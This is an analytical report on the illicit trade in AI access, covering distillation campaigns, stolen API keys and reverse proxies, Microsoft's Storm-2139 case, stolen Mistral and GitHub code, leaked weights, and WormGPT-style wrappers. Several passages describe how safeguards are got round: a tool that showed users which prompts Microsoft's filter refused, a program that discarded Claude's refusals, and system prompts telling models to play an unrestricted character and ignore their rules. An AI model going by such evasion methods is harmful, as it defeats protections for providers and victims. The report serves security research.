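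Distillation is training one model on another's answers. Developers do it legitimately with their own models, but a company can also send a competitor's model a very large number of questions and train its own on the replies. This doesn't give the company the competitor's weights, and it usually breaks the terms of service. Doing this at scale requires many accounts, because a single one would quickly hit its limits or attract attention.

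Anthropic has accused others of using fraudulent accounts and proxy services in coordinated distillation campaigns, according to Socure's *What Fake Accounts Are Really Costing AI Platforms*. Socure sells identity checks that would help stop fake accounts. Anthropic can see traffic that outsiders can't, but it is also the injured party, and such accusations rest partly on judgment. The provider has to decide whether separate accounts belong together and whether their questions are meant to produce training data, and a company testing a model on thousands of sample questions can look much the same.

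The accusation also doesn't establish who was buying what. A company could pay a relay for ordinary access and send its own questions through it. It could also open the fake accounts itself, in which case it isn't a customer of the resale trade. Or it could buy the conversations of a relay's other customers, a trade that people in the relay business talk about but nobody has verified.

Sysdig's 2024 study records one intruder asking a model to write a program for collecting answers in bulk. The program was to hold non-stop conversations with Claude 3 Opus through a proxy, up to five at a time. It saved each finished conversation to a folder whose name began "uncurated_raw_gens" and threw away any reply in which Claude refused or mentioned "AI".

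This program's folder name and filtering suggest that the intruder was making training data and wanted none of Claude's refusals in it. Sysdig presents the program more broadly, as a sign that attackers use AI to improve their tools. The conversations started as creative writing, so a hobbyist who wanted a better role-play model is more likely to have written the program than a rival AI company. The example shows that somebody could use stolen access for distillation, at least on a small scale.

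### State-linked groups

Governments have used commercial AI for hacking. Dupont and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used AI agents to attack targets and steal data. That account is not evidence that a state bought stolen access.

The Artex campaigns come closer, because the keys were stolen. Amazon attributes them with moderate confidence to several separate groups connected to China, based on the language of the instructions, time-zone settings, tools and choice of targets. These groups could be government agencies, contractors or ordinary criminals. The operators told their agents to leave out targets in mainland China and government domains. If that rule covered foreign governments, it suggests criminals who want to avoid trouble more than it suggests spies. Another Artex campaign used live deepfakes to try to defeat identity checks at cryptocurrency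 exchanges, which also suggests a financial motive.

SOCRadar argues that a state able to adapt a powerful model to its own data has no need for WormGPT. This argument is weaker for stolen accounts, because a well-funded agency could pay for Claude or ChatGPT but might prefer a stolen account, which points to an innocent company and avoids a payment trail. However, the agency could also steal keys itself, which would be safer than trusting a seller who might be an undercover police officer. State purchases are therefore possible but remain an inference.

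### Why forums give a skewed picture

People post on forums when they need something, so beginners are overrepresented in forum posts. Sophos found forum members asking each other for help with basic set-up and access. Dupont and colleagues rated 40% of the discussions they studied as technically simple and 32% as expert. They also warn that skilled members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, and that some posters are undercover analysts who have to join in regularly to keep their cover.

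Much of the talk about AI on criminal forums has little to do with serious attacks. BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, collected more than 7,400 posts about AI from criminal forums and Telegram channels for *Threat Zone 2026*. According to BI.ZONE's *Dark AI*, about 1% of the posts it analysed dealt with using AI throughout an attack, which would be roughly 75 posts. Bitsight describes the early discussion of jailbreaks as largely noisy and unverified, but thinks it showed where criminals' interest was heading.

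The most numerous buyers have little reason to visit these forums. A programmer in Shanghai can find a relay on a shopping site, and role-players have their own communities. Dupont and colleagues excluded discussions of AI pornography and non-consensual sexual images as peripheral to cybercrime, so their study can't measure demand for sexual content. Permiso's single leaked key served 75,000 role-play requests in two days, while the 163 forum discussions contain 2,264 messages from seven months. Requests and posts aren't directly comparable, but a researcher who read only the forums would not guess that role-play was the main use in the 2024 captures.

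The most dangerous users can be absent from these markets for other reasons. Flashpoint says that criminals now run customised models on their own machines and no longer need to buy access on public forums. Flashpoint sells monitoring of criminal markets, so it has an interest in warning about hidden threats. Open-weight models are also still weaker than the best commercial ones, so criminals who want the strongest models need an account with the provider. However, they can steal the keys themselves instead of buying them, as happened in the Artex operation.

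The number of buyers in a group does not indicate how much harm the group does. A role-player with a stolen key mainly costs the key's owner money, although some of the material Permiso recorded was much worse than that. One person with a scanning tool can use the same key to look for weaknesses in hundreds of other organisations. MONST3R-AI's spending limit would also let that person keep the charges on each key small, so the owner may never notice the theft or call in an investigator.

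## Lawsuits, account bans and takedowns

An AI provider sometimes detects the misuse of a key before its owner does, because the provider's filters check what each customer asks for. Finding the people who sold the access is harder, since their requests pass through servers set up to hide them. The most detailed public account of such a search comes from Microsoft's lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139. (Microsoft labels a group it has not fully identified with "Storm" and a number.)

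### How Microsoft found Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys for the Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud, to make images that its rules forbid. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), software classifies each prompt and result, other programs look for repeated violations, and authorised employees can read whatever the software flags. Microsoft stores prompts and results for up to 30 days, although approved customers can opt out. Its investigators found that the keys had come from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

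Microsoft discovered the thefts because the forbidden images set off its filters. A thief who used the same keys for ordinary programming would not have set them off, so this kind of detection is more likely to find thefts that involve sexual or violent material.

The complaint describes two programs. Users ran the first, de3u, a simple interface for requesting pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image model. It told them when Microsoft's filter had refused a prompt, which helped them learn to get around the filter. De3u sent each request to a server running the second program, oai-reverse-proxy, which was also the software Permiso found most often in thefts from its clients. The proxy passed the request to Microsoft with a stolen key, saved the picture on a machine at an Amazon address in Virginia and returned it to the user. It also logged prompts.

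According to the complaint, the misuse lasted from 26 July until at least 17 September 2024, more than seven weeks after Microsoft first noticed it. Microsoft says it would have gone on longer if the company had not cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, but does not explain in the complaint why stopping it took that long. Investigators may have left some keys working to watch the thieves, as Permiso did with its honeypot, or the thieves may have kept finding new ones. Microsoft also alleges that the defendants continued the wider scheme until at least January 2025, despite losing the keys.

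### What followed the seizure

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. It sued under computer fraud, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The case became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

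The court could act against people living abroad because the network used one .net and one .org address, and companies based in Virginia run the registries for all addresses with those endings. A judge can order a registry to hand over an address wherever its owner lives. The court let Microsoft seize a website that was part of the proxy network.

Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would help Microsoft identify the people involved, learn how the service made money and find more of its infrastructure. He is a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which brings these cases. Microsoft has since published names but very little about money. The complaint does not state the service's revenue, its number of customers or the total loss to the owners of the keys. It alleges at least 2,500 deliberate bypasses of Microsoft's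 protections. The law allows $200 to $2,500 for each, or $500,000 to $6.25 million in total, but these awards do not depend on what the sellers earned.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the case became public, members of the group speculated in its chat channels about who the unnamed defendants were. One wrote that "Fiz", another member, had accidentally revealed a real first name on code-sharing sites. Some posted personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

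Others wrote to the lawyers to blame their colleagues. An email sent on 11 January, the day after the case became public, accused "Drago" of using and selling Azure access. Another email described a Discord server and a website where people sold Azure keys, and a proxy with more than 3,500 users. That would be about four times as many as Poison Claude had, but the writer was accusing other people of a crime and had reason to exaggerate their importance.

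Microsoft calls this reaction evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact". The emails show that some members were frightened, but Microsoft gives no evidence that anyone stopped. It also doesn't say how much the seized website helped it identify the defendants. In the complaint, it mentions only "investigation and discovery" (discovery is the legal process for obtaining evidence from other people and companies). Fiz's alias was part of the name of the GitHub account that published de3u, so the defendants' carelessness with names may have helped identify them as much as the seizure did.

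### Creators, providers and users

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft filed an amended complaint naming four people who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. They used the names Fiz, Drago, cg-dot and Asakuri online. Microsoft's accusations against them have not been tested at trial.

Microsoft's announcement divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price; and users, who made the images. The complaint groups creators and providers together as "Infrastructure Provider Defendants" and treats everyone else as an end user. This suits a lawsuit that holds each defendant responsible for a joint scheme, but the announcement's version is more informative about the trade because it separates writing the software, which anyone can then copy, from running a service with stolen keys. The two can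 overlap, however. Microsoft lists cg-dot as a creator, but the complaint alleges that cg-dot also had what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

Microsoft accuses seven people of using the stolen access, four of whom allegedly made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, do not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft chose whom to sue, so these seven are not a representative sample of customers, but even among them, some may only have wanted a cheap image generator.

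It is less clear how the thieves got the keys. Microsoft's announcements say the group collected credentials from public sources, but the complaint says the precise method is unknown for at least some of them. It adds that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in stolen data, so some of the keys may have come from other criminals. The lawsuit documents the resale of AI access, but it doesn't show a thief selling keys to a gateway.

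### Where the case stands

No judgment, settlement or arrest in the case appears to be public. Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals to American and foreign police and had identified two more people, in Illinois and Florida. It withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It also dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois, whom the complaint links to the original oai-reverse-proxy, but kept the right to refile them.

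In *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its Digital Crimes Unit's cases, Microsoft says that it "severed the group's revenue streams" but mentions no penalty for anyone. Other entries record arrests and prison sentences, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned a penalty here if there had been one.

If the defendants never respond, the court will probably rule for Microsoft by default. It did so in an earlier case against two unnamed defendants, in which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction after nobody objected. Such a ruling would help Microsoft seize more websites, but it would add no evidence about the size of the network, because nobody would have challenged Microsoft's account.

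### How providers link accounts

Most misuse never leads to a lawsuit. The provider closes the accounts it has identified and tries to work out which others belong to the same operator. Accounts that share a payment card, network address or pattern of use are probably connected.

Resellers can evade each of these checks. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026), summarising Lenhard's research, describes operators who sign up with stolen or temporary cards. A provider that looks for one card behind many accounts would miss operators who use a new card each time.

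Network addresses were a useful signal of abuse in Okta's study of the AI video company, where 251 addresses accounted for 105,000 sign-up attempts, but they work less well against residential proxies. The Hacker News quotes Okta warning that the home connections behind these proxies often have little or no history of abuse, which makes them risky to block. A provider that blocks one may shut out a genuine customer.

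A device can be harder to disguise than an IP address. iTnews' *Microsoft device telemetry key to unmasking alleged Scattered Spider hacker* describes a criminal case unrelated to AI access. The FBI alleges that a 19-year-old used a VPN to open an account with an internet service. Each Windows installation has its own identifier, and Microsoft used the service's time-stamped records to find the one on the suspect's computer. That identifier was linked to other IP addresses, in Tallinn, New York and Thailand, at times that matched logins to the suspect's Snapchat, Apple and Facebook accounts. Companies also use such identifiers to spot repeated free-trial sign-ups from one computer. The identifiers might therefore expose somebody who registers accounts for a gateway from their own laptop, but they wouldn't identify the gateway's customers, whose requests arrive from its server.

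Behaviour is probably the hardest thing for a large gateway to hide. When a gateway moves a customer from one account to another partway through a programming job, both accounts receive parts of the same files. A provider could link the accounts by comparing the text, but that means analysing customers' work, which some business customers pay to avoid. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic evidently believes it can tie many accounts to one organisation, though outsiders can't check its evidence.

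Even a ban that isn't permanent can hurt a reseller. At Poison Claude's prices, $100 of free credit brought in at most $15. If the cloud company closed each account after half the credit was used, Poison Claude would earn at most $7.50 per account and need twice as many accounts to serve the same customers. Hackaday similarly argues that anything that raises fraudsters' costs encourages them to look for easier targets.

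Banning an account whose key was stolen would punish a paying customer. The provider can instead cancel the key and issue a new one, as Microsoft did. Until it knows about the theft, though, it may treat the victim as the abuser. According to Microsoft's complaint, the company usually gives customers a chance to explain, but can suspend them if the abuse is severe or continues.

### Payment trails

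Many gateways take cryptocurrency, whose transactions are usually public but don't include names. Investigators can follow the money until it reaches an exchange, a company that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money and normally knows who its customers are.

No investigator seems to have published a payment trail for a seller of AI access. The closest example involves EvilTokens, an email account takeover service that Microsoft and its partners shut down in September 2026. Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Dismantles EvilTokens, an AI-Powered Phishing Service Tied to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes* reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, traced about $1.1 million passing through the operator's wallets between October 2025 and June 2026. London police arrested two men on 11 September, but it is unclear from the report whether the payments led police to them.

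The $1.1 million is a better, though imperfect, measure of a business than any count of forum posts. EvilTokens products cost from about $600 to $1,500, plus monthly fees, so the total represents at most about 1,800 purchases. The payments began four months before the service's first known advertisement, in February 2026, so either the operator had earlier customers or the wallets received income from something else.

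YAM Store, a Chinese-language marketplace for hijacked and fraudulent Microsoft and Google accounts, accepted Alipay and WeChat Pay as well as cryptocurrency, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Disrupts Chinese-Language Phishing Kit Ecosystem Behind Over a Billion Messages* (2026). Alipay and WeChat Pay hold far more information about their users than a cryptocurrency wallet reveals, but foreign investigators would normally need help from the Chinese authorities to get it. Microsoft worked with the Japanese police and disabled more than 20,000 accounts, according to a summary of an article by Masada, in *Disrupting the Service Economy Behind Transnational Cybercrime Operations*. The summary does not mention any arrests.

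Undercover purchases can fill some of the gaps. In a case made public in May 2026, Microsoft's investigators posed as customers of a service that disguised malware as legitimate software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Group Operating Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool* reports that they learned its prices, which ranged from $5,000 to $9,500, and located its infrastructure. Microsoft was still working with the FBI and Europol, the EU's police agency, to identify who ran it.

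### After a takedown

Infostealers supply much of this market, so disrupting them should reduce the number of stolen logins. In May 2025 Microsoft and its partners seized about 2,300 web addresses belonging to Lumma, one of the most widely used infostealers. Microsoft says Lumma infected more than 394,000 Windows computers between March and May, which is 130,000 to 200,000 a month, depending on how much of the three months the count covers. If infostealers infected 11.1 million machines in 2025, as Flashpoint's figure suggests, Lumma accounted for roughly 15% to 20% of infections in an average month.

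Lumma probably survived its May 2025 takedown. Microsoft describes its action as ongoing, with a programme for seizing new addresses to stop the operators rebuilding. The malware-disguising service that Microsoft's investigators infiltrated had been active since at least that month, and Lumma was among the programs it disguised.

In June 2026 Microsoft took legal action against two more infostealer operations, Amadey and StealC, after finding that they shared infrastructure. It treated them as a single conspiracy under the racketeering law, as it had with Storm-2139. Less than two months later, a vendor gave away the logs from 5,871 machines that Okta analysed. The vendor may have collected some of them before June, so the giveaway doesn't prove that the action failed, but log sellers still had logs to give away as advertising.

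The best evidence on returning sellers comes from Storm-1152, a Vietnamese operation that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft says its action, which it dates to September 2023, cut fraudulent sign-ups by around 60%. On 31 July 2024 the law firm Cahill (2024) announced that it had obtained a further injunction for Microsoft because the defendants had violated the first. The operators had therefore resumed within ten months, or had never stopped. A 60% cut would still have been useful if it lasted.

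Forums can return even faster. The FBI seized BreachForums in May 2024, but it reopened within weeks. In February 2026 a member posted the alleged WormGPT customer list there. A forum's value lies mainly in its members and their reputations, which can move together to a new address.

### The warning on Poison Claude

Okta did not go to court over Poison Claude, and its report to Cloudflare led only to a phishing warning on the main website. Cloudflare apparently took no action against the second address, which customers' software used. The Hacker News reports that this address was using Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for keeping out bots. Cloudflare was therefore still helping to protect the part of the service that delivered Claude.

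The warning would put off new customers, who have to visit the website to buy access. Existing customers might never see it, because they had already set up their coding assistant to use the other address. Cloudflare's reasons are not public, but the phishing label may not have fitted the other address, since a phishing page tricks visitors into handing over a password and this address only answered requests from software.

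Cloudflare did more in the EvilTokens case, banning hundreds of projects and addresses linked to the operation. A court order and a police investigation supported Microsoft's request. Hosting companies may be more willing to act on a judge's order than on a security firm's report, particularly when the service does not attack its own customers.

Even a complete block by Cloudflare might have interrupted Poison Claude only briefly. Cloudflare sat between the service's server and the internet, so the operators could have replaced it with another company and sent customers a new address. The accounts behind the service would have kept working unless Amazon and Anthropic found and closed them.

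### Who committed the next crime

Stolen access also makes other crimes harder to solve, as Kirk points out. If someone uses a gateway running on stolen keys to write malware, the provider's records show the name of the company that owns the key and the gateway's network address. Only the gateway's operator can connect the request to a customer, and may know that customer only by a username and a cryptocurrency payment. If the gateway buys its access from another relay, investigators have to repeat the process with that relay's operator.

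Criminals who use the hacking tool MONST3R-AI with stolen keys get the same protection. Victims of the scans may find the attacker's server, but the AI provider's billing records will point to the keys' owner, who then has to convince the provider, and perhaps the police, that somebody else was responsible.

The operator's records are the best way to solve this problem. Storm-2139's proxy logged prompts and saved the images it handled, so whoever obtained the server would have had evidence against its users. Blocking a web address, as Cloudflare did with Poison Claude's main site, doesn't provide these records. It also warns the operator, who can delete the records before police seize the server.

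### Prosecutions

There appears to be no public criminal case from 2025 or 2026 against anyone for selling stolen access to AI models, but police and prosecutors have acted against people in related trades.

| Operation | What it sold | Action against people |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Access to image models through stolen keys | Civil lawsuit against four named people; criminal referrals in preparation in February 2025 |
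| Fake ONNX | Kits for stealing logins | An Egyptian court sentenced members to two to three years in prison in February 2026 |
| RaccoonO365 | Kits for stealing Microsoft logins | Arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 |
| EvilTokens | A service for taking over email accounts | Two arrests in London in September 2026 |
| OnlyFake | AI-generated images of identity documents | Guilty plea in New York; $1.2 million forfeited |

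The OnlyFake case is the closest to the trade in AI accounts, because the service's products could help account farmers pass identity checks. OnlyFake generated at least 10,000 fake documents between about 2021 and 2024, according to Thubron's *US arrests OnlyFake operator*. Its operator, a Ukrainian extradited from Romania, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy involving fraudulent identity documents. Thubron mentions no sale of AI access.

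The lack of prosecutions does not mean that the trade is small. Microsoft lists eight operations from November 2024 to June 2026, and only two of the entries mention arrests or sentences. In the Fake ONNX case, the sentences came 15 months after the seizure of its websites. The Storm-2139 case is now almost two years old, but prosecutors can keep charges sealed until they make an arrest, and some defendants appear to live in countries unlikely to extradite them, such as Iran.

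Some prosecutions of people who sell AI access may also have gone unnoticed, because someone who sells stolen logins for banks, shops and ChatGPT can face ordinary fraud charges that never mention AI. Resellers who only broke a provider's terms of service may not have committed a crime, and the provider can close their accounts without proving anything in court.

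## Stolen models and source code offered for sale

The keys in the Storm-2139 case stopped working once Microsoft cancelled them. An AI company can't disable copied files, so its source code or weights could be worth far more to a thief than a login. Few offers of such files are well documented. The two clearest, both from May 2026, were for source code and came from TeamPCP, a group that plants malicious code in free software that other programmers install.

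### The Mistral listing

Mistral is a French company that publishes some of its AI models for anyone to download and sells access to other models. In May 2026, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) called Mini Shai-Hulud infected a Mistral developer's computer through TanStack, a popular set of free tools for building websites. The worm steals developers' credentials for publishing software, then uses them to release infected versions of the victim's own software. Mistral (2026) reports in its security notice that infected copies of its packages were online for about three hours on the night of 11 May.

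The thieves also accessed some of Mistral's private code. According to the French technology site Clubic, TeamPCP told the site French Breaches that it had to hurry to copy the repositories (project folders with their change history) before Mistral noticed and revoked the keys. If that is true, revoking the keys limited the theft.

An account using TeamPCP's name soon advertised the files on a criminal forum. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes an archive of about 450 repositories and 5 gigabytes, which the seller said covered training, testing and running models, as well as future projects. The seller asked for $25,000, promised to sell to only one buyer, and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody bought it within a week.

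The price was negotiable, and the sellers invited Mistral itself to buy, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026), a Russian report, adds that they offered to delete the files if Mistral paid. The listing was therefore both a sale and a ransom demand, and the sellers may have expected Mistral to be the most likely buyer.

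In the post, the seller offered no samples to download and told buyers to confirm the seller's identity from notes that TeamPCP had left in earlier attacks. The post listed some of the archives by name, and Hackread printed 24 of the names. Several suggest work on models, such as "mistral-inference-internal" (inference means running a trained model) and "mistral-finetune-internal". Another, "pfizer-rfp-2025", appears to refer to a request for proposals from the drug company Pfizer.

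Mistral confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that attackers had compromised a code management system. It said the files were not part of its core code and the attack had not affected its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments. A spokesperson told French journalists that the intruders had reached only non-critical repositories. Clubic reports that, as proof, the attackers shared an extract containing code for managing customers, API subscriptions and billing.

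That extract is consistent with Mistral's account. Billing code is less central to an AI company than its models, although it could help somebody look for weaknesses in the service. But Mistral had good reason to play down the theft, TeamPCP had good reason to exaggerate it, and no third party has published an examination of the whole archive. Mistral's security notice tells customers how to check their own computers but does not mention the repositories.

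The archive probably contained no important model weights. Hackread's account of the listing doesn't mention any, and a seller who had them would surely have advertised them. The archive was also small. Even at half a byte per weight, which is heavy compression, 5 gigabytes would hold at most 10 billion weights. Some of Mistral's small models would fit, but Mistral has already published several of those. A model with 65 billion weights, stored at the usual two bytes each, takes 130 gigabytes, or 26 times the size of the archive.

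TeamPCP's deadline passed around 19 or 20 May, but the press reports confirm neither a sale nor a free release of the files.

### The September listing

On 16 or 17 September 2026, another account advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum, this time as the "full source code". Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, reports that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, writes that the code on offer looked a lot like the material from May and included some of the same repository names.

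News sites had printed two dozen of the matching names in May, so a fraudster with no files could have copied them. A name that Mistral recognised but that had never been public would be stronger evidence that the seller had stolen files.

If the files are real, their dates should show whether they came from a new theft. Git, the system most programmers use to track their code, stores a date with every saved change. If the latest change in the September archive dates from before the theft in May, the seller is probably reselling the old files. A genuine change from July or August would mean someone had regained access or never lost it.

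A seller can fake the dates, because Git lets the person saving a change set any date. Faking the change itself is much harder, because Git calculates an identifier for each change from the code and its earlier history, and Mistral can check its own records for that identifier. Even real old dates don't prove that the theft was old, since a new intruder might copy only projects that nobody had worked on since spring.

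Mistral's denial fits a resale, because selling old files again requires no new break-in. The September seller could have bought the archive from TeamPCP, belonged to the group, or received a copy from a member. Only in the first case would anyone have paid for it. The listing is also slight evidence that TeamPCP had not published the files, because few people would pay for something they could download. But criminals do sell free data to people who don't know it is free. The seller of 20 million supposed OpenAI accounts in 2025 appears to have been selling old stealer logs.

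### GitHub's code

A week after the Mistral listing, TeamPCP offered GitHub's source code for sale. The Hacker News reports that the group asked for at least $50,000 for about 4,000 repositories. It again said it would sell to one buyer and then destroy its copy, or publish the files free if nobody paid. This time it said the offer was "not a ransom" and that it had no interest in extorting GitHub.

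GitHub confirmed the theft. An employee had installed a poisoned add-on for a code editor, and the attackers used it to copy internal repositories. GitHub said that TeamPCP's claim of roughly 3,800 repositories was "directionally consistent" with what it had found so far. This offer is the best supported of these because the victim's findings roughly match the seller's number.

The evidence on money is weaker. LAPSUS$, another extortion group, joined the sale, and The Hacker News gives the joint asking price as $95,000. MyBroadband's *Github hacked, bidding war for source code at R1.6 million* (2026) instead describes that sum as an offer TeamPCP said it had received. A real bid would show that somebody was willing to pay nearly twice the minimum for stolen code. But only the sellers vouch for the bid, and they could have invented it to push up the price.

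Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included* reports that LAPSUS$ offered the files to the highest private bidder on 13 June and threatened to release them publicly if nobody bought them. Either the $95,000 deal fell through, there never was one, or the sellers were offering the files a second time after promising to sell them only once. At least two groups were involved by then, so a buyer had even less assurance that no other copy would survive.

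It is unclear whether LAPSUS$ carried out its threat. An automated tracker, SOCRadar's *Ransomware Intelligence* (2026), marked the June listing as "Data Leaked". But it dates the attack to 13 June, although GitHub had disclosed the theft in May, so the software seems to have filled in the entry from the listing alone. The label may mean only that LAPSUS$ had added GitHub to its site.

The stolen code included internal projects for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. Copilot relies largely on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its code could show buyers how GitHub instructs those models and filters their answers, but it would not give them the models themselves. Daily Security Review thinks the code of CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws, would help attackers by showing them which flaws the tool misses.

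The sellers asked about $56 per repository for Mistral's code and about $13 for GitHub's. Repositories vary so much in size and value that this comparison means little, but neither price suggests that the sellers expected wealthy buyers to bid against each other. A legitimate competitor would risk a lawsuit by using stolen code, and an ordinary criminal would mainly want the passwords and security flaws in it, which lose value as the victim replaces or fixes them.

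### The people behind TeamPCP

On 26 August 2026, Australian police arrested two alleged TeamPCP hackers over global supply chain attacks and charged them with a total of 14 offences. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) lists Mistral and GitHub among the group's alleged victims. Police estimate that the attacks hit more than 1,000 organisations and that the hackers stole over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data.

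Mistral's 5 gigabytes would be less than 2% of that data, and the stolen credentials were probably more important. In March 2026 TeamPCP had tampered with LiteLLM, a free program that companies use to send requests to many AI models. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) cites an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that this attack alone collected cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. Some of those secrets would be directly useful to the resale gateways, though nobody has traced any from LiteLLM to a gateway.

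The 21-year-old, whom KrebsOnSecurity describes as the group's leader, said in a July interview that he had earned about $20,000 in total from the work. He also said he stopped in March, before the Mistral and GitHub listings, and that at least one other person took over. If so, his income doesn't show whether either sale succeeded. He had reason to understate his role, and one of the charges against him is dealing with proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more. The courts have not yet tested his account or the charges.

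Finding out who sold what will be difficult because TeamPCP is a loose group. Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group described it as a community of individually skilled people with "one clear center of gravity". After somebody published the worm's code, the group offered a $1,000 prize for the largest attack using it and said it would buy useful access from entrants. A forum account using the TeamPCP name could belong to any of several people, and more than one of them could have copies of the same files.

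OpenAI was a victim of the same campaign. According to CNews, the worm infected the computers of two employees with access to a limited set of internal code repositories, and the attackers took some repository credentials. OpenAI replaced its security certificates and told Mac users to update its apps. CNews does not mention OpenAI's code being offered for sale.

### Extortion over a stolen model

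Thieves can also make money from a stolen model by extorting its owner instead of finding an outside buyer. According to Mitchell's summary of Google's September 2026 report, attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare company and threatened to release both unless the company paid a ransom.

This is the clearest of the recent cases in which criminals took an actual model and tried to profit from it. Google did not name the company, and Mitchell's summary doesn't cover the size of the ransom, whether the company paid, or what the model did. The model could have been a small program trained on the company's own laboratory data. Drug research can be valuable enough by itself that the attackers might have demanded the same ransom without the model.

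A specialised model probably has few outside buyers. A criminal has little use for a program that predicts how a certain class of drug behaves, for example, and a rival drug company would take a serious legal risk by buying it. The owner would lose the most if the model were released, so it is the most likely buyer. Extorting the owner also doesn't require the thief to be able to run the model.

Google described a second company, a maker of AI tools for generating media. Attackers stole its source code, prompts, model scripts and passwords or keys, and tried to extort this company too. Mitchell's list doesn't include the model weights, although the scripts and keys might have helped the attackers reach them. Google also reported thefts of AI material from government and technology organisations, but the summary gives no count.

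Paying a ransom can't make a copied model safe again. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) warns the group's victims to treat all stolen data as a lasting risk, because associated criminals are likely to use it long after the theft.

### Weights that leaked without a sale

Model weights have leaked several times since 2022, and in the best-known cases nobody is known to have sold them.

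In October 2022 someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories and anime-style pictures. Its image models and source code soon appeared on public file-sharing networks. Hobbyists ran the models at home, and some merged them into new models. NovelAI could still sell its service but couldn't stop people from using the copies.

The LLaMA leak began with legitimate access, which Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but they had already spread widely, and volunteers quickly wrote software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, to the public that July.

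In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and testers noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a file's source. Mistral did not treat the leak as a disaster, and its better models stayed private.

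| Case | What got out | Were weights included? | What is known about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Image models and source code | Yes | No known sale |
| LLaMA, 2023 | A family of language models | Yes | No known sale |
| "Miqu", 2024 | A compressed copy of an old Mistral model | Yes | No known sale |
| Mistral, May 2026 | About 450 code repositories | No sign of any | $25,000 asked |
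| GitHub, May 2026 | About 3,800 code repositories | No sign of any | $50,000 asked, then $95,000 asked or offered |
| Healthcare company, reported September 2026 | Drug research and an AI model | Probably | Ransom demanded, outcome unknown |

The people who released LLaMA and miqu seem to have cared more about getting attention or sharing the models than about making money. Once they had posted the files, nobody could easily sell them. TeamPCP threatened to publish what it was selling, which would also have made it hard to sell. This is one reason to doubt that TeamPCP had turned down good offers.

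The leaked models were also weaker than the best of their time or had limited uses. The leaks show that weights can get out of companies, but not what the weights of a leading commercial model would sell for.

### Criminal chatbots sold as new models

Most of the criminal AI models that researchers have examined are wrappers, services that pass the customer's questions to an existing model with some added instructions. Forum advertisements can still give the impression that criminals have many models of their own. Sellers offer "WormGPT", "FraudGPT" and "EvilGPT" as chatbots without safety rules, and The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* quotes one security executive who says there are hundreds of such models on the dark web.

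The security company Cato Networks found that the sellers of two later WormGPT versions, one running on Mixtral and the other on Grok, had each written a system prompt instructing the model to play an unrestricted character and ignore its normal rules. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the software adds to every conversation without showing them to the customer.

Writing such a prompt takes very little work compared with training a model, and the seller doesn't need a large collection of text, hundreds of specialised chips or engineers with training expertise. Cato saw some evidence of criminals recruiting AI experts to build custom models, but the two tools it examined were adaptations of existing models.

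The wrapper also meets customers' demand for a model that doesn't refuse their requests. Dupont and colleagues found that forum discussions of AI focus much more on models' refusals than on their price. A model that will write a phishing email may be worth €60 a month to a beginner, even if a better model would refuse. Sellers have charged about €550 a year for such services and €5,000 for a private setup, which could simply be a free model installed on the buyer's own server with the instructions already written.

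A wrapper is easier to stop when the underlying model's developer controls access to the model. xAI could look for a wrapper's distinctive instructions in Grok's traffic and cut off the accounts that send them. Cato's researcher said this could become a "cat-and-mouse game", since the seller can reword the prompt and get another key. Mistral cannot cut off users of Mixtral this way because the model's weights are open.

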